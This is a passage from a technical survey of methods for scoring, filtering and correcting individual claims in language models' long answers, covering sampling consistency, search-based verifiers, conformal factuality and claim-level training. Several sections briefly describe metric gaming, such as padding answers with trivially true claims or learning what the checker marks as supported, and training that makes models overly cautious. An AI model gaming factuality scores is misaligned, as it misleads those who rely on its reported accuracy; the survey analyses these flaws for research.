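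Even confidence scores with a moderate AUROC are useful for filtering claims. Keeping only the more confident half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims raised accuracy on biographies from 0.72 to about 0.90. For every 1,000 claims, this filter would reduce the number of incorrect claims from about 280 to 50 and the number of correct ones from about 720 to 450. It therefore removes about four fifths of the errors, but also more than a third of the correct claims. That loss may be acceptable in a summary that needs only a few reliable facts, but too large for a full biography.

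A fixed cutoff is harder to choose for a new subject. On Llama 4's biographies, a cutoff tuned on the other dataset gave an F1 of 0.812, no better than accepting every claim, which would score about 0.81. Bouchard and colleagues concluded that a cutoff tuned on one dataset works almost as well on the other, because the cutoff tuned on the biographies scored 0.840. On the science and geography questions, even the cutoff tuned for them did no better than accepting every claim.

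Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the five models tested, and it also split the answers into claims and labelled each claim correct or incorrect. To check for favouritism, Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel 400 claims from each of four models, half labelled correct and half incorrect. GPT-4o agreed with 92% of the labels on Gemini 2.5 Flash's own claims and 89% to 92% of those on the other three models' claims. This is fairly good evidence against strong favouritism, but both graders could make the same mistakes, and no person checked these labels.

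The labels may partly explain why the scores did worse on science and geography. A true statement about a mountain is labeled incorrect if the Wikipedia article doesn't mention it. If the model repeats that statement in every answer, the share is high and the statement counts as a confident error.

### Why consistent errors defeat sampling

The share of repeated answers that contain a claim estimates how likely the model is to make that claim. If a model makes a false claim in 95% of its answers, all ten repeated answers will contain it about 60% of the time. Sampling a hundred answers would estimate the 95% more precisely, but it wouldn't make the claim look more doubtful.

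Long answers can make a model look more certain than it is. Each word depends on the words before it, so a wrong profession near the start of a biography tends to lead to a matching education, employer and list of awards. If most repeated answers start with the same mistake, they will also agree on many of the invented details. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which a model got someone's profession wrong and invented a biography to match. The repeated biographies were similar, but the model's answers varied when it was asked only about the person's profession.

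In IUQ, the model answers up to three separate questions about each claim. The same model then estimates how far its replies contradict that claim and the claims before it. IUQ combines this estimate with the share of repeated answers. It also lowers the confidence score of claims that follow a contradicted one, by less the further away they are.

Fan and colleagues tested it on six models' answers about 50 people and 50 other topics. GPT-4o labelled the claims by checking them against Wikipedia. The table shows the average AUROC. The figures for CCP leave out GPT-4o because its word probabilities weren't available.

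| Score | Biographies | Other topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCP | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| Share of repeated answers | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Graph (closeness) | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

Questions seem to help more when added to the share than on their own. But the gain is small, and the claims are about only 50 people, so there are fewer independent observations than claims. Lowering confidence in later claims contributed little. Without it, the average over four of the models fell from 0.856 to 0.849 on biographies.

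The published formula for IUQ's uncertainty also has a problem. It multiplies the share of answers that imply a claim by a weight that grows with contradiction, so a claim would get a higher uncertainty score when more answers repeat it. The program that produced these results presumably calculates something else.

Separate questions can expose a detail that the model invented to fit the rest of its text, but not a misconception that it repeats however the question is worded, as with the errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

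### Compared with looking things up

In the clearest comparison from 2023, looking claims up worked better than relying on the model's own consistency. Min and colleagues tested a self-consistency method, which checks each claim against other answers by the same model. Its F1 for finding unsupported claims was 66.0% on text from InstructGPT and 48.4% on text from ChatGPT, while Inst-LLaMA with Wikipedia passages scored 78.7% and 61.9%. Self-consistency also scored lower than rejecting every claim. But F1 depends on the cutoff for rejecting a claim, so the method may still have ranked claims usefully.

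A year later, the evidence was more favourable to internal signals. In a human evaluation, Fadeeva and colleagues found their CCP pipeline competitive with a fact-checking tool that used outside knowledge.

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a strong model can judge claims from memory as well as a system that searches. It compares several verifiers on two collections of answers. An automatic checker labelled the claims in VeriFastScore, and human annotators labelled those in FaStFact. The main score is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The last column shows how many unsupported claims each verifier accepted.

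| Verifier | F1, VeriFastScore data | F1, FaStFact data | Unsupported claims accepted, FaStFact data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, from memory | 61.3% | 70.7% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1, FActScore's method | 64.8% | 64.6% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1, SAFE's method | 63.4% | 62.1% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1, VeriScore's method | 63.4% | 60.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from memory | 65.1% | 72.2% | 42% |
| EAVer, an 8-billion-parameter model that searches | 73.4% | 74.1% | 36% |

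On the human labels, GPT-4.1 did better from memory than with any of the three search methods, but on the automatic labels it did 2 to 3.5 points worse. The better result from memory doesn't show that searching makes GPT-4.1 less accurate, because the test scores a verdict only if the verifier's claim closely matches the wording of a labelled claim. Methods that split text more finely have fewer matches, so the test graded FActScore's method and GPT-4.1 from memory on partly different claims.

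The results suggest that a search pipeline has to be good to beat a strong model's memory. EAVer did so on both collections with a much smaller model. These verifiers judged other models' answers, so the results are better evidence of how useful a knowledgeable second model is than of how reliable a model's confidence in its own text is.

The share of unsupported claims that a model accepts from memory can also overstate its errors. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of the unsupported claims in the VeriFastScore data, but "unsupported" there means that the automatic checker found no support in its search results, so some of those claims are probably true.

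### Using confidence to decide what to trust

A model's own confidence can complement a document that is already in the prompt. For example, FRANQ, a 2025 method by Fadeeva and colleagues, combines separate estimates for claims that are faithful to the documents and claims that are not. For long answers, it bases the first estimate on the model's word probabilities with the documents in the prompt, and the second on its word probabilities without them.

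The researchers tested FRANQ on long answers to 76 questions and scored how well it chose which claims to drop, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The main version, which fits separate calibration curves for faithful and unfaithful claims, scored between 0.18 and 0.35 for the four small models. It beat every single-signal method on three of the models and came close on the fourth. A version that fits both curves to all the claims scored 0.40 for one model and −0.05 for another. According to the paper, some version of FRANQ always came first, but a user would have to choose the version in advance.

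In a harder test, using short answers by Llama 3B, the researchers rewrote half of the retrieved passages to contain plausible errors. The score for faithfulness alone fell to −0.03, slightly worse than random, because following the text could make an answer wrong. The model's probabilities without the documents scored 0.41. FRANQ scored 0.48, but the researchers had switched it to using those probabilities for faithful claims as well. Someone who didn't know that the documents were unreliable would have had no reason to make that change.

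### Searching only when in doubt

Confidence can also determine which claims need a search. FIRE (2025) checks one claim at a time and keeps searching until it is confident enough to give a verdict. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it used about 38 searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE. Its accuracy in these tests is less certain because one row of results may be a copying error. On the VeriFastScore data, their paper reports the same F1 for FIRE and SAFE to two decimal places, and nearly identical values on the other measures.

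EAVer checks the whole answer in one run. It lists the claims, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it searches for the group and writes a short summary of the evidence, which it can use for all the group's claims. With Qwen3-8B as its model, EAVer needed only 3.1 searches per answer.

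The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,447 examples of this process, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct labels. Without this training or search, Qwen3-8B accepted about 90% of unsupported claims in both collections.

Using confidence ratings to decide when to search reduced EAVer's average number of searches on the FaStFact data from 7.7 to 4.1 and raised F1 from 72.2% to 74.1%. But the ratings didn't reliably predict which verdicts would be right. On the VeriFastScore data, EAVer was right on 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims.

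Zheng and colleagues suggest that low-confidence claims often contain unusual names, which make searches precise, while medium-confidence claims can seem familiar and lead to vague searches. For example, a search for the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and the 1922 ceremony, so a verifier can easily confuse the two.

This approach can't catch errors the model is confident about, because they never trigger a search. Suppose a model is confident about 700 of 1,000 claims, 35 of which are false, and doubtful about the other 300, half of which are false. Searching only for the doubtful ones saves 70% of the searches, but even a perfect search would miss 35 of the 185 errors. Searching selectively is acceptable if the alternative is no checking, but it is a poor choice if confident errors are the most harmful, as they may well be in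 medicine.

Another option is to do the searching in advance. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* (2025) trains probes on text whose names, dates and other details a search-based checker has labelled as real or invented. The trained probe can then flag a doubtful name as soon as the model writes it, without a search. It can also flag a misconception that the model repeats in every answer, which comparing repeated answers would miss, but only if the model's activations differ from those for true statements.

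### What each method costs

The table gives approximate costs per answer. The first three rows assume 25 claims and ten repeated answers, or six replies to one question per claim. The other rows are for typical answers in the papers that describe or test each system.

| Method | Searches | Work for language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of repeated answers | 0 | 11 calls, plus 250 checks by a small entailment classifier |
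| Graph | 0 | 31 calls, plus 750 checks |
| Questions about each claim | 0 | 176 calls, plus 125 checks |
| VeriScore | 23 | 37 calls |
| VeriFastScore | 14 | 1 call |
| EAVer | 3 | 1 run with several steps |

A method that avoids searches can still use many model calls and tokens. Questioning the model about every claim takes almost five times as many calls as VeriScore, although most of the replies are short. Fan and colleagues report that IUQ uses 47% more tokens than a graph-based method. For GPT-4o's biographies, IUQ generated about 44 questions and 133 short replies per answer.

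Reading the word probabilities takes much less computation, but the better methods add to it. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple probability scores took about 3% as long as writing the answer. CCP took 46% as long on a graphics processor, because its entailment classifier has to compare many alternative words.

Their own method replaces the classifier with counts of which words appear next to each other in Wikipedia. If a model has written "$1," and could continue with "699" or "499", the two numbers probably contradict each other, since they tend to appear next to the same words. "An" and "the" have different neighbours, so the method treats the choice between them as a matter of wording. On an ordinary processor, the method took less than 6% of the time needed to generate the text.

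CCP remained slightly better overall on 9,359 claims by 16 models, but the new method was more accurate on the first claims it flagged. Up to the point where each method had caught a fifth of the errors, on average 78% of the claims the new method flagged were wrong, compared with 69% for CCP. These early flags matter most to a reader who will check only a few claims.

Lookup has also become faster. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore needs about 100 seconds for a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, because it searches for evidence and gives a verdict separately for each claim. VeriFastScore instead uses each sentence as a search query. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on VeriScore's output, then reads the answer and all the search results together and writes a list of claims with verdicts.

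Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, but their average times give a speedup of about 4.5 times. VeriScore averages 21.4 seconds for searching and 83.0 for running its models, compared with 13.5 and 9.5 for VeriFastScore. Searching now takes longer than running the model, so a faster model would save little more time.

VeriFastScore, the faster version of VeriScore, agrees with the original more closely on overall scores than on single claims. Their scores have a correlation of 0.94 across models and 0.80 across answers. But VeriFastScore gave the same verdict on only 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave the opposite verdict on 18%, and left out 15%. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for VeriScore when ranking models, but a weak one for telling a reader which claims to trust. None of these figures measures how often either system is right,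 since VeriScore makes mistakes too.

Ten more answers of 300 tokens each require the answering model, which may be large and expensive, to generate 3,000 tokens. VeriFastScore's small model processes about 4,000 tokens of search results and generates a list of claims about as long as the answer. If the answering model is large, repeated sampling can easily cost more than this kind of lookup. Simple probability scores and the method by Dentan and colleagues need no extra answers. But in the tests by Fan and colleagues, which didn't include the newer method, simple probability scores ranked claims much worse than repeated sampling did.

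## What can be done with the scores of single claims?

The simplest use of claim scores is to delete every claim that scores below a cutoff. But even a strict cutoff leaves errors in many long answers. If 30 independent claims are each 98% likely to be correct, all 30 are correct only 55% of the time ($0.98^{30}$). For a 90% chance that the whole answer is correct, each claim would have to be 99.65% likely to be correct. Real errors tend to occur together, so error-free answers are probably more common than they would be if claims were independent.

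### Choosing a cutoff that protects whole answers

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the cutoff by looking at whole answers. Their method, conformal factuality, applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that compares a new case with labelled ones. It has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ calibration answers, label every claim in them as correct or not, and score every claim with any method.
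2. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that leaves no false claim. It lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible cutoff.
3. Sort these cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the share of answers that may still contain an error and the brackets mean rounding up.
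4. Delete the claims in each new answer that score below this cutoff, and have a language model turn the rest into text.

Suppose that the biography of Ilse Brandvold, the invented chemist, is one of the calibration answers:

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She was a chemist | 0.95 | Yes |
| She was Norwegian | 0.90 | Yes |
| She taught in Oslo | 0.80 | Yes |
| She won the Nobel Prize | 0.70 | No |
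| She was born in Bergen | 0.60 | Yes |
| She was born in 1911 | 0.40 | No |

The lowest safe cutoff for this answer is just above 0.70, which also removes the true claim about Bergen. With 99 calibration answers and an error target of 10%, the method uses the 90th smallest cutoff, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that cutoff is 0.85, the method keeps only the claims in a new answer that score at least 0.85.

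The new answer has a lowest safe cutoff of its own, which nobody knows. If it comes from the same source as the 99 calibration answers, its cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than 0.85, so filtering at 0.85 removes every false claim. The method therefore guarantees that

$$P(\text{no false claim remains}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

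The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even one that assigns random numbers. With poor scores, the filter has to delete more true claims to remove the false ones. Reaching 90% therefore doesn't show that the scores are good, and how much text remains is a better test.

### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is an average over answers like those in the calibration set, not the probability that a particular claim or answer is correct. The other 10% of answers may each contain one false claim or several. An answer with no claims left counts as a success because it contains no false claim.

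The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a company that calibrates once and keeps the cutoff may have a true success rate above or below 90%. With 99 calibration answers, that rate would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across repeated calibrations. The guarantee no longer applies if users start asking different kinds of questions. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that current filters did not hold up well when the questions changed or when the retrieved documents included distracting ones.

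Like FActScore, the filter checks claims one at a time, so it would accept the merged biography of the two Dick Hanleys. Mohri and Hashimoto assume the model writing the final text neither adds nor drops a claim.

They tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowdworkers' labels. If they couldn't verify a claim, they labelled it false. A claim's score was the number of times it appeared in five more answers to the same prompt, and GPT-4's stated confidence broke ties.

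| Prompts | Answers without a false claim, before | After | Claims deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies from FActScore | About 25% | About 80% | About half |
| Questions typed into Google | About 78% | About 93% | About a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | About 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

Most biographies lost about half their claims, but a few lost all of them. Only advice to use a search engine remained in an answer about the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera. These results are for a model from 2023, and a newer model that makes fewer errors should lose less text at the same target.

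### Guarantees for each topic, or for less than perfection

A filter can meet its target on average while missing it on some kinds of question. Suppose that 80% of questions are about famous people and 20% about obscure ones. If 97.5% of the filtered answers about famous people are free of errors but only 60% of those about obscure people are, the average is still 90%. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered answers were much less often correct when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data.

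Their method lets the cutoff depend on the prompt, so that the guarantee holds within each group chosen in advance, such as each medical field. It can't give an exact guarantee for every individual question, because without strong assumptions about the data, that would require deleting almost everything.

Cherian and colleagues also tried to keep more of the text. On medical questions with a 10% error target, filtering by agreement among repeated answers kept 24% of the claims. A learned combination of four scores kept 39%, which is clearly better but still removes most of the claims.

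Their other solution is to weaken the guarantee. For each prompt, the program picks a probability that the answer will be free of errors, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports it to the reader. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have removed nearly all of GPT-3.5's answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. In tests, the reported probabilities lay between 50% and 85% and matched how often the answers were free of errors.

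Someone who can tolerate a few errors may prefer to limit the share of false claims among those that remain. This is harder to guarantee, because a stricter cutoff can raise that share. If one of ten remaining claims is false, the share is 10%, but it rises to 20% if a stricter cutoff removes five true claims. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by starting from the strictest setting and loosening it only as long as the estimated risk stays within the limit. In medical question answering, the paper reports that this method gives tighter control and keeps more true claims than existing methods.

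### When one claim depends on another

Deleting a step from an argument can make the later steps impossible to follow. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example in which a model calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the results equal. The ordinary filter deletes the second calculation but keeps the equation based on it. Every remaining claim is true, but a reader can't check where the equation came from.

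In their method, GPT-4o first lists which other claims each claim relies on. The filter then considers only sets that include everything their claims rely on, and calibrates the choice among those sets. On mathematics problems, the method reached 90% under this stricter definition while keeping at least 80% of the claims. Biographies mostly don't need this because their claims are largely independent of each other, as with a person's birthplace and profession.

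### Reaching the target by saying nothing

Systems that search in several rounds, using each round's results to choose the next search, have more chances to go wrong. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied conformal filtering to such systems on three sets of questions. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of the answers were fully supported, depending on the model and the questions. With a 95% target, the figure rose to between 96% and 97%, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims.

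The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the sets. The last column leaves out empty answers.

| Questions | Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Remaining answers fully supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 80% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| Trivia | 90% | 78% | 60% | 90% |
| Trivia | 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |
| Google searches | 80% | 65% | 45% | 70% |
| Google searches | 90% | 32% | 20% | 74% |
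| Google searches | 95% | 10% | 4% | 72% |

A stricter target made the remaining answers more reliable on trivia, but on the Google questions it mostly produced more empty answers, and the few that remained were hardly better than before. The 72% for those few is an average over 100 ways of dividing the data. Pooling all the divisions gives about 63%, which is well within the range for unfiltered answers.

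One reason may be that the score multiplies a document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim. A sentence saying that someone was born in 1911 is very similar to one saying 1913, so a false claim can score high. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* found that scores from small entailment models worked better than a language model's confidence.

The small calibration set probably contributed too. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers at a time, and for a 95% target the rule then takes the cutoff in position 30, which is the highest. A single calibration answer with a high-scoring false claim could therefore leave most new answers empty. They found the same trade-off with the newer GPT-6 Luna in a follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), in which the model decides when to stop searching.

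### A guarantee about the labels

Conformal factuality guarantees agreement with whoever labelled the calibration claims. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge this, and note that the labeller could be a domain expert, a crowdworker or an automatic fact-checker. In Rehman and Yeh's tests, the model that wrote the answers also split them into claims and labelled the claims. Their 95% target therefore means that 95% of filtered answers should contain nothing that this model would reject.

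The stated guarantee can be well above the true share of answers without false claims if the labeller shares the answering model's misconceptions. Suppose that 15% of answers repeat a popular misconception with a score near 1, and that the labeller also marks it as true. The calibration then treats these claims as true, so the cutoff doesn't remove them. If the misconceptions are unrelated to the other errors, a stated guarantee of 90% means that only 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the filtered answers are free of false claims.

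A labeller that rejects true claims causes the opposite problem. The verifier from the earlier examples rejects 10% of them. If its errors are independent, it would reject at least one claim in 88% of flawless 20-claim answers. Each of those answers would then need a cutoff, possibly a high one, and the filter would delete far more text than necessary.

The most direct remedy is to have people label the calibration set. At the $4 per answer that Min and colleagues paid in 2023, labelling 99 biographies would cost about $400. Annotators can save work by checking each answer's claims from the highest score down and stopping at the first false one, because the claims below it don't affect the cutoff. They would have to repeat the labelling whenever the answering model or the kind of question changed much.

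If a model has to do the labelling, people can still check a sample of the filtered answers. Suppose they find that 5% of all filtered answers pass the labeller but contain a false claim. At most 10% fail by the labeller's standard, so at most 15% contain a false claim, and the guarantee drops from 90% to 85%. The 5% is an estimate, and a sample of 100 answers would leave it uncertain by several percentage points. People also have to measure it on whole filtered answers, because the labeller's average error rate on single claims doesn't show how often it misses the high-scoring false claims that remain.

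### Correcting claims instead of deleting them

Evidence against a claim may also contain the right answer. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses FactReasoner's probabilities to decide which claims to change. A second model receives the original answer, the claims with a probability below 0.5 and the passages connected to them. It rewrites those claims and leaves out any that the evidence doesn't settle. FactReasoner then scores the new version, and the program keeps it only if factual precision has risen. The process repeats until precision reaches a set level or stops improving.

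The test of FactCorrector used 200 answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About half of the answers in the full collection contain errors that were deliberately added with a language model. The table compares FactCorrector with a model that revises the answer from memory, without evidence.

| Model | Precision before | After revising from memory | After FactCorrector |
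| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Granite-4.0-small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The first three models made most of their gain without looking up any evidence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the Reddit discussions in training. Looking things up mattered more on biographies, where revising from memory lowered precision for two of the four models.

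FactReasoner produced these scores and also guided the corrections, so the scores partly measure how well the rewriting model followed its instructions. A human evaluation of 30 answers was less favourable. FactCorrector fixed 67% of the false claims but preserved only 61% of the correct ones. The average answer had 2.3 false claims and 4.4 correct ones. The method fixed about 1.6 errors per answer and lost about 1.2 correct claims, a loss that precision doesn't measure.

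Conflicting evidence makes the problem worse. In another test, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave the method 100 true claims, each with passages for and against it. According to an AI judge, the method kept the claim's meaning in 87 cases with Mixtral, 78 with Granite and 60 with Llama.

Correction can also undo a conformal guarantee, because the calibration didn't cover the rewritten claims. To keep the guarantee, the calibration answers have to go through the same correction before anyone labels them.

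### Correcting medical answers

The best evidence from human experts comes from cancer medicine. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer questions using medical guidelines. The system split each answer into claims, typically seven, and retrieved new guideline passages for each claim. It rewrote any claim it judged false, checked it again up to three times, and then revised the whole answer. It also counted details about the patient in the question as evidence, since no guideline would mention them.

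| Questions | False claims caught | Flagged claims that were false | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 on prostate cancer, used for tuning | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 86% | 8% | 3% |
| 40 real cases from a tumour board | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |

Outside the tuning set, the system missed about half of the false claims. It rarely flagged correct claims, so it made few answers worse. Answers about the tumour board cases, in which specialists from several fields discuss a patient's treatment, had the most room for improvement. In the other two test sets, the system found nothing to correct in more than 80% of the answers.

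The 50% improvement is encouraging but less certain than the result for the 60 cancer questions, because one researcher, supervised by a physician, judged the tumour board answers, while four physicians independently rated the answers to the cancer questions. The paper's abstract reports that the method detected 80% of hallucinations, but the detection rates in its results range from 0% to 50%. Doctors should therefore still expect some errors in a checked answer.

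The balance between missed errors and false alarms depends partly on the prompt. When Vladika and colleagues added four worked examples to the instructions, the share of false claims caught on the tuning set rose from 44% to 78%, but the share of flagged claims that were actually false fell from 95% to 61%. They preferred to catch more errors because the rewriting step can leave a wrongly flagged claim unchanged. That is reasonable for a system that corrects claims, but a system that deletes flagged claims would lose more correct information.

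### Training a model on claim scores

Filtering and correction repeat their work for every answer. Training could instead teach the model which of its claims to leave out. In CURE, the method of *Think Through Uncertainty*, the model first reasons about the question and then lists its claims with a confidence for each. VeriScore labels the claims, and the training has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples, and then gets rewards for claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.
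2. It learns from pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidences. The preferred version has high confidence in supported claims, about 0.5 in inconclusive ones and close to 0 in unsupported ones.
3. It gets a reward of $1-\varepsilon$ for each correct claim and $-\varepsilon$ for each incorrect one. This reward doesn't apply to the confidences, so it shouldn't distort them.

With the paper's main setting of $\varepsilon$ = 0.6, a claim that is correct with probability $p$ gets $p - 0.6$ points on average, so it is worth including only if $p$ is above 0.6. At $\varepsilon$ = 1, a correct claim would get no points and an incorrect one would lose a point, so including an uncertain claim could only lower the total. The researchers found that this setting did make the model too cautious.

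Training confidence and correctness with a single reward worked less well. As the model improved, high confidence was justified more often, and about 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9. Training the two in separate stages raised AUROC on a set of varied questions from 0.62 to 0.67.

CURE raised the share of correct claims in Llama-3.1-8B's biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%. An earlier training method reached 47.1%, and the paper's headline gain of 39.9% is relative to that figure. The confidences improved on two of three test sets, but on biographies they were slightly worse than word probabilities from the model without CURE training, with an AUROC of 0.68 instead of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.19 instead of 0.12.

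The percentages of correct claims aren't quite comparable, because CURE lists its own claims while VeriScore extracts those of the other models. A model can learn to raise its percentage by splitting true statements into smaller claims or adding easy ones, without gaining any knowledge. CURE's reward encourages this, because four small true claims receive four times the reward of one large one. The relevance check limits the padding but probably doesn't prevent it entirely.

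*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to label their reasoning steps, rather than their final claims, as reliable or unreliable. VeriScore measures the share of supported claims in each step, and steps below a cutoff are labelled unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or soften whatever came from those steps. The model learns to produce both the labels and the more cautious answer by itself. Smaller models get a second round of training in which they imitate a larger one.

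The first round raised Llama-3.1-8B's average VeriScore on five sets of prompts from 61.5 to 71.8, and Qwen3-14B's from 67.5 to 73.1. Reinforcement learning that directly rewards factual answers reached about 68 for Llama and 69 for Qwen. Models trained to refuse when uncertain did much worse, because a refusal scores 0.

The labels seem to control the model's output. When Luo and colleagues changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers got longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

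But the Qwen models' answers also became 56% to 63% shorter. VeriScore only partly penalises this, because supported claims beyond a set number don't count towards coverage. If that number is 20, an answer with 28 supported claims out of 40 scores 82%, and one with 15 out of 16 scores 83%. The second answer is more reliable but has only about half as many supported claims, so which is better depends on whether the reader needs reliability or coverage more.

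Both methods use VeriScore for the training labels and the main test scores. A model could therefore score higher by learning which claims VeriScore marks as supported, such as facts that appear word for word in search snippets, and dropping true claims that are harder to find in search results. Luo and colleagues also report gains on two sets of questions with known answers, which is some evidence that their models learned more than that. Human labels on the long answers would be a stronger test.

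For factual questions, giving the model documents still helps far more than training it to recognise its own uncertainty. On biographies, Qwen3-8B scored 39.9 with neither, 49.7 after the first round of this training, 84.4 with retrieved documents and 86.5 with both.

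## What does the score of a whole answer say about a model?

Factual precision depends only on what an answer contains. Min and colleagues illustrate this with a biography of Mary I of England. The biography correctly says that she lost her place in the line of succession after her father annulled his marriage to her mother, and that her half-brother Edward VI became king in 1547. Its precision is high even though it leaves out how she regained her place and became queen.

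Models with nearly the same score can differ greatly in how much information their answers contain. On biographies of 500 people, FActScore's ChatGPT verifier gave GPT-4 73.1% and ChatGPT 71.6%. But GPT-4's answers averaged 61 claims and ChatGPT's 37, and GPT-4 refused slightly fewer prompts (12% compared with 16%). Multiplying the score, the claims per answer and the share of prompts answered gives roughly 39 supported claims per prompt for GPT-4 and 22 for ChatGPT.

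How refusals are scored can matter even more. Suppose a model refuses half of all prompts, and a source supports 90% of the claims in its other answers. FActScore leaves out the refusals and gives the model 90%. If refusals counted as 0, as they do in VeriScore, the model's average precision would be 45%. Luo and colleagues report that a method for making Qwen3-8B refuse when uncertain lowered its average VeriScore from 65.6 to 30.2. We can't tell from this drop whether the refusals prevented errors, because an answer with only false claims also scores 0.

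### Counting what an answer covers

Recall is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. Nobody has a complete list of those facts for a biography, so F1@K, the measure behind VeriScore, assumes that a full answer has $K$ supported claims. For an answer with $n$ claims, $S$ of them supported, the formula given earlier simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{n+K}\ \text{ if } S\le K, \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2S}{n+S}\ \text{ if } S>K$$

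Marinescu and colleagues use $K$ = 32 for biographies. An answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 scores 40/57 = 0.70. An answer with five claims, all supported, scores 10/37 = 0.27, although its precision is perfect.

The choice of $K$ can change which model scores higher. Suppose that one model's answers each have 10 claims, all supported, and another's each have 40 claims, 30 of them supported. With $K$ = 10, the first model scores 1.00 and the second 0.86. With $K$ = 32, they score 0.48 and 0.83. Marinescu and colleagues set $K$ close to the average number of claims in each dataset, while Song and colleagues used the median over the models in their test. If $K$ is the median, adding several wordy models to a comparison can raise $K$ and lower the scores of all the others.

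F1@K also rewards guessing until an answer has $K$ supported claims. Up to that point, adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above $S/(n+K)$, which is half the current score. For the answer with 20 supported claims out of 25, that threshold is 35%, so adding a claim that is probably unsupported can still raise the expected score. Beyond $K$, a new claim must be more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim. Because of the reward for guessing, I'd be wary of training a model on this score with a high $K$.

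F1@K also doesn't check which facts are present. The biography of Mary I could reach 32 supported claims with details about her childhood and still not explain how she became queen. A list of required facts for each prompt would solve this, but someone has to write it. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), this approach is used in KnowMT-Bench (2025), a test of medical, legal and other knowledge in conversations.

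### Raising the score without knowing more

Precision is easy to inflate with obvious claims. The invented biography of Ilse Brandvold has four supported claims out of six, or 67%. Adding 14 claims, such as that she was a person and that she was once a child, raises this to 18 out of 20, or 90%. The same additions raise F1@K even more, from 0.21 to 0.69 with $K$ = 32.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model could go with this. They wrote a few sample biographies full of obvious statements, and others that repeated one easy fact in different words, then had Mistral-7B produce more text in each style. They then trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write that way about new people.

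Their remedy, CORE, removes such claims between splitting and judging:

1. The user or a language model lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes".
2. A classifier estimates how probable each claim is, given each of these statements. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of the highest of these probabilities, so a more surprising claim has a higher weight.
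3. A program discards claims that follow from the obvious statements. From the rest, it picks the set with the largest total weight in which no claim entails another. It also limits how many of the chosen claims may go beyond the sentence they came from.
4. The verifier judges only the claims in this set.

Suppose "Brandvold was a scientist" has a probability of 0.10 and "Brandvold was a chemist" has a probability of 0.02. Their weights are 2.3 and 3.9. Being a chemist entails being a scientist, so CORE keeps only the claim that she was a chemist. Ten paraphrases of that claim would count only once.

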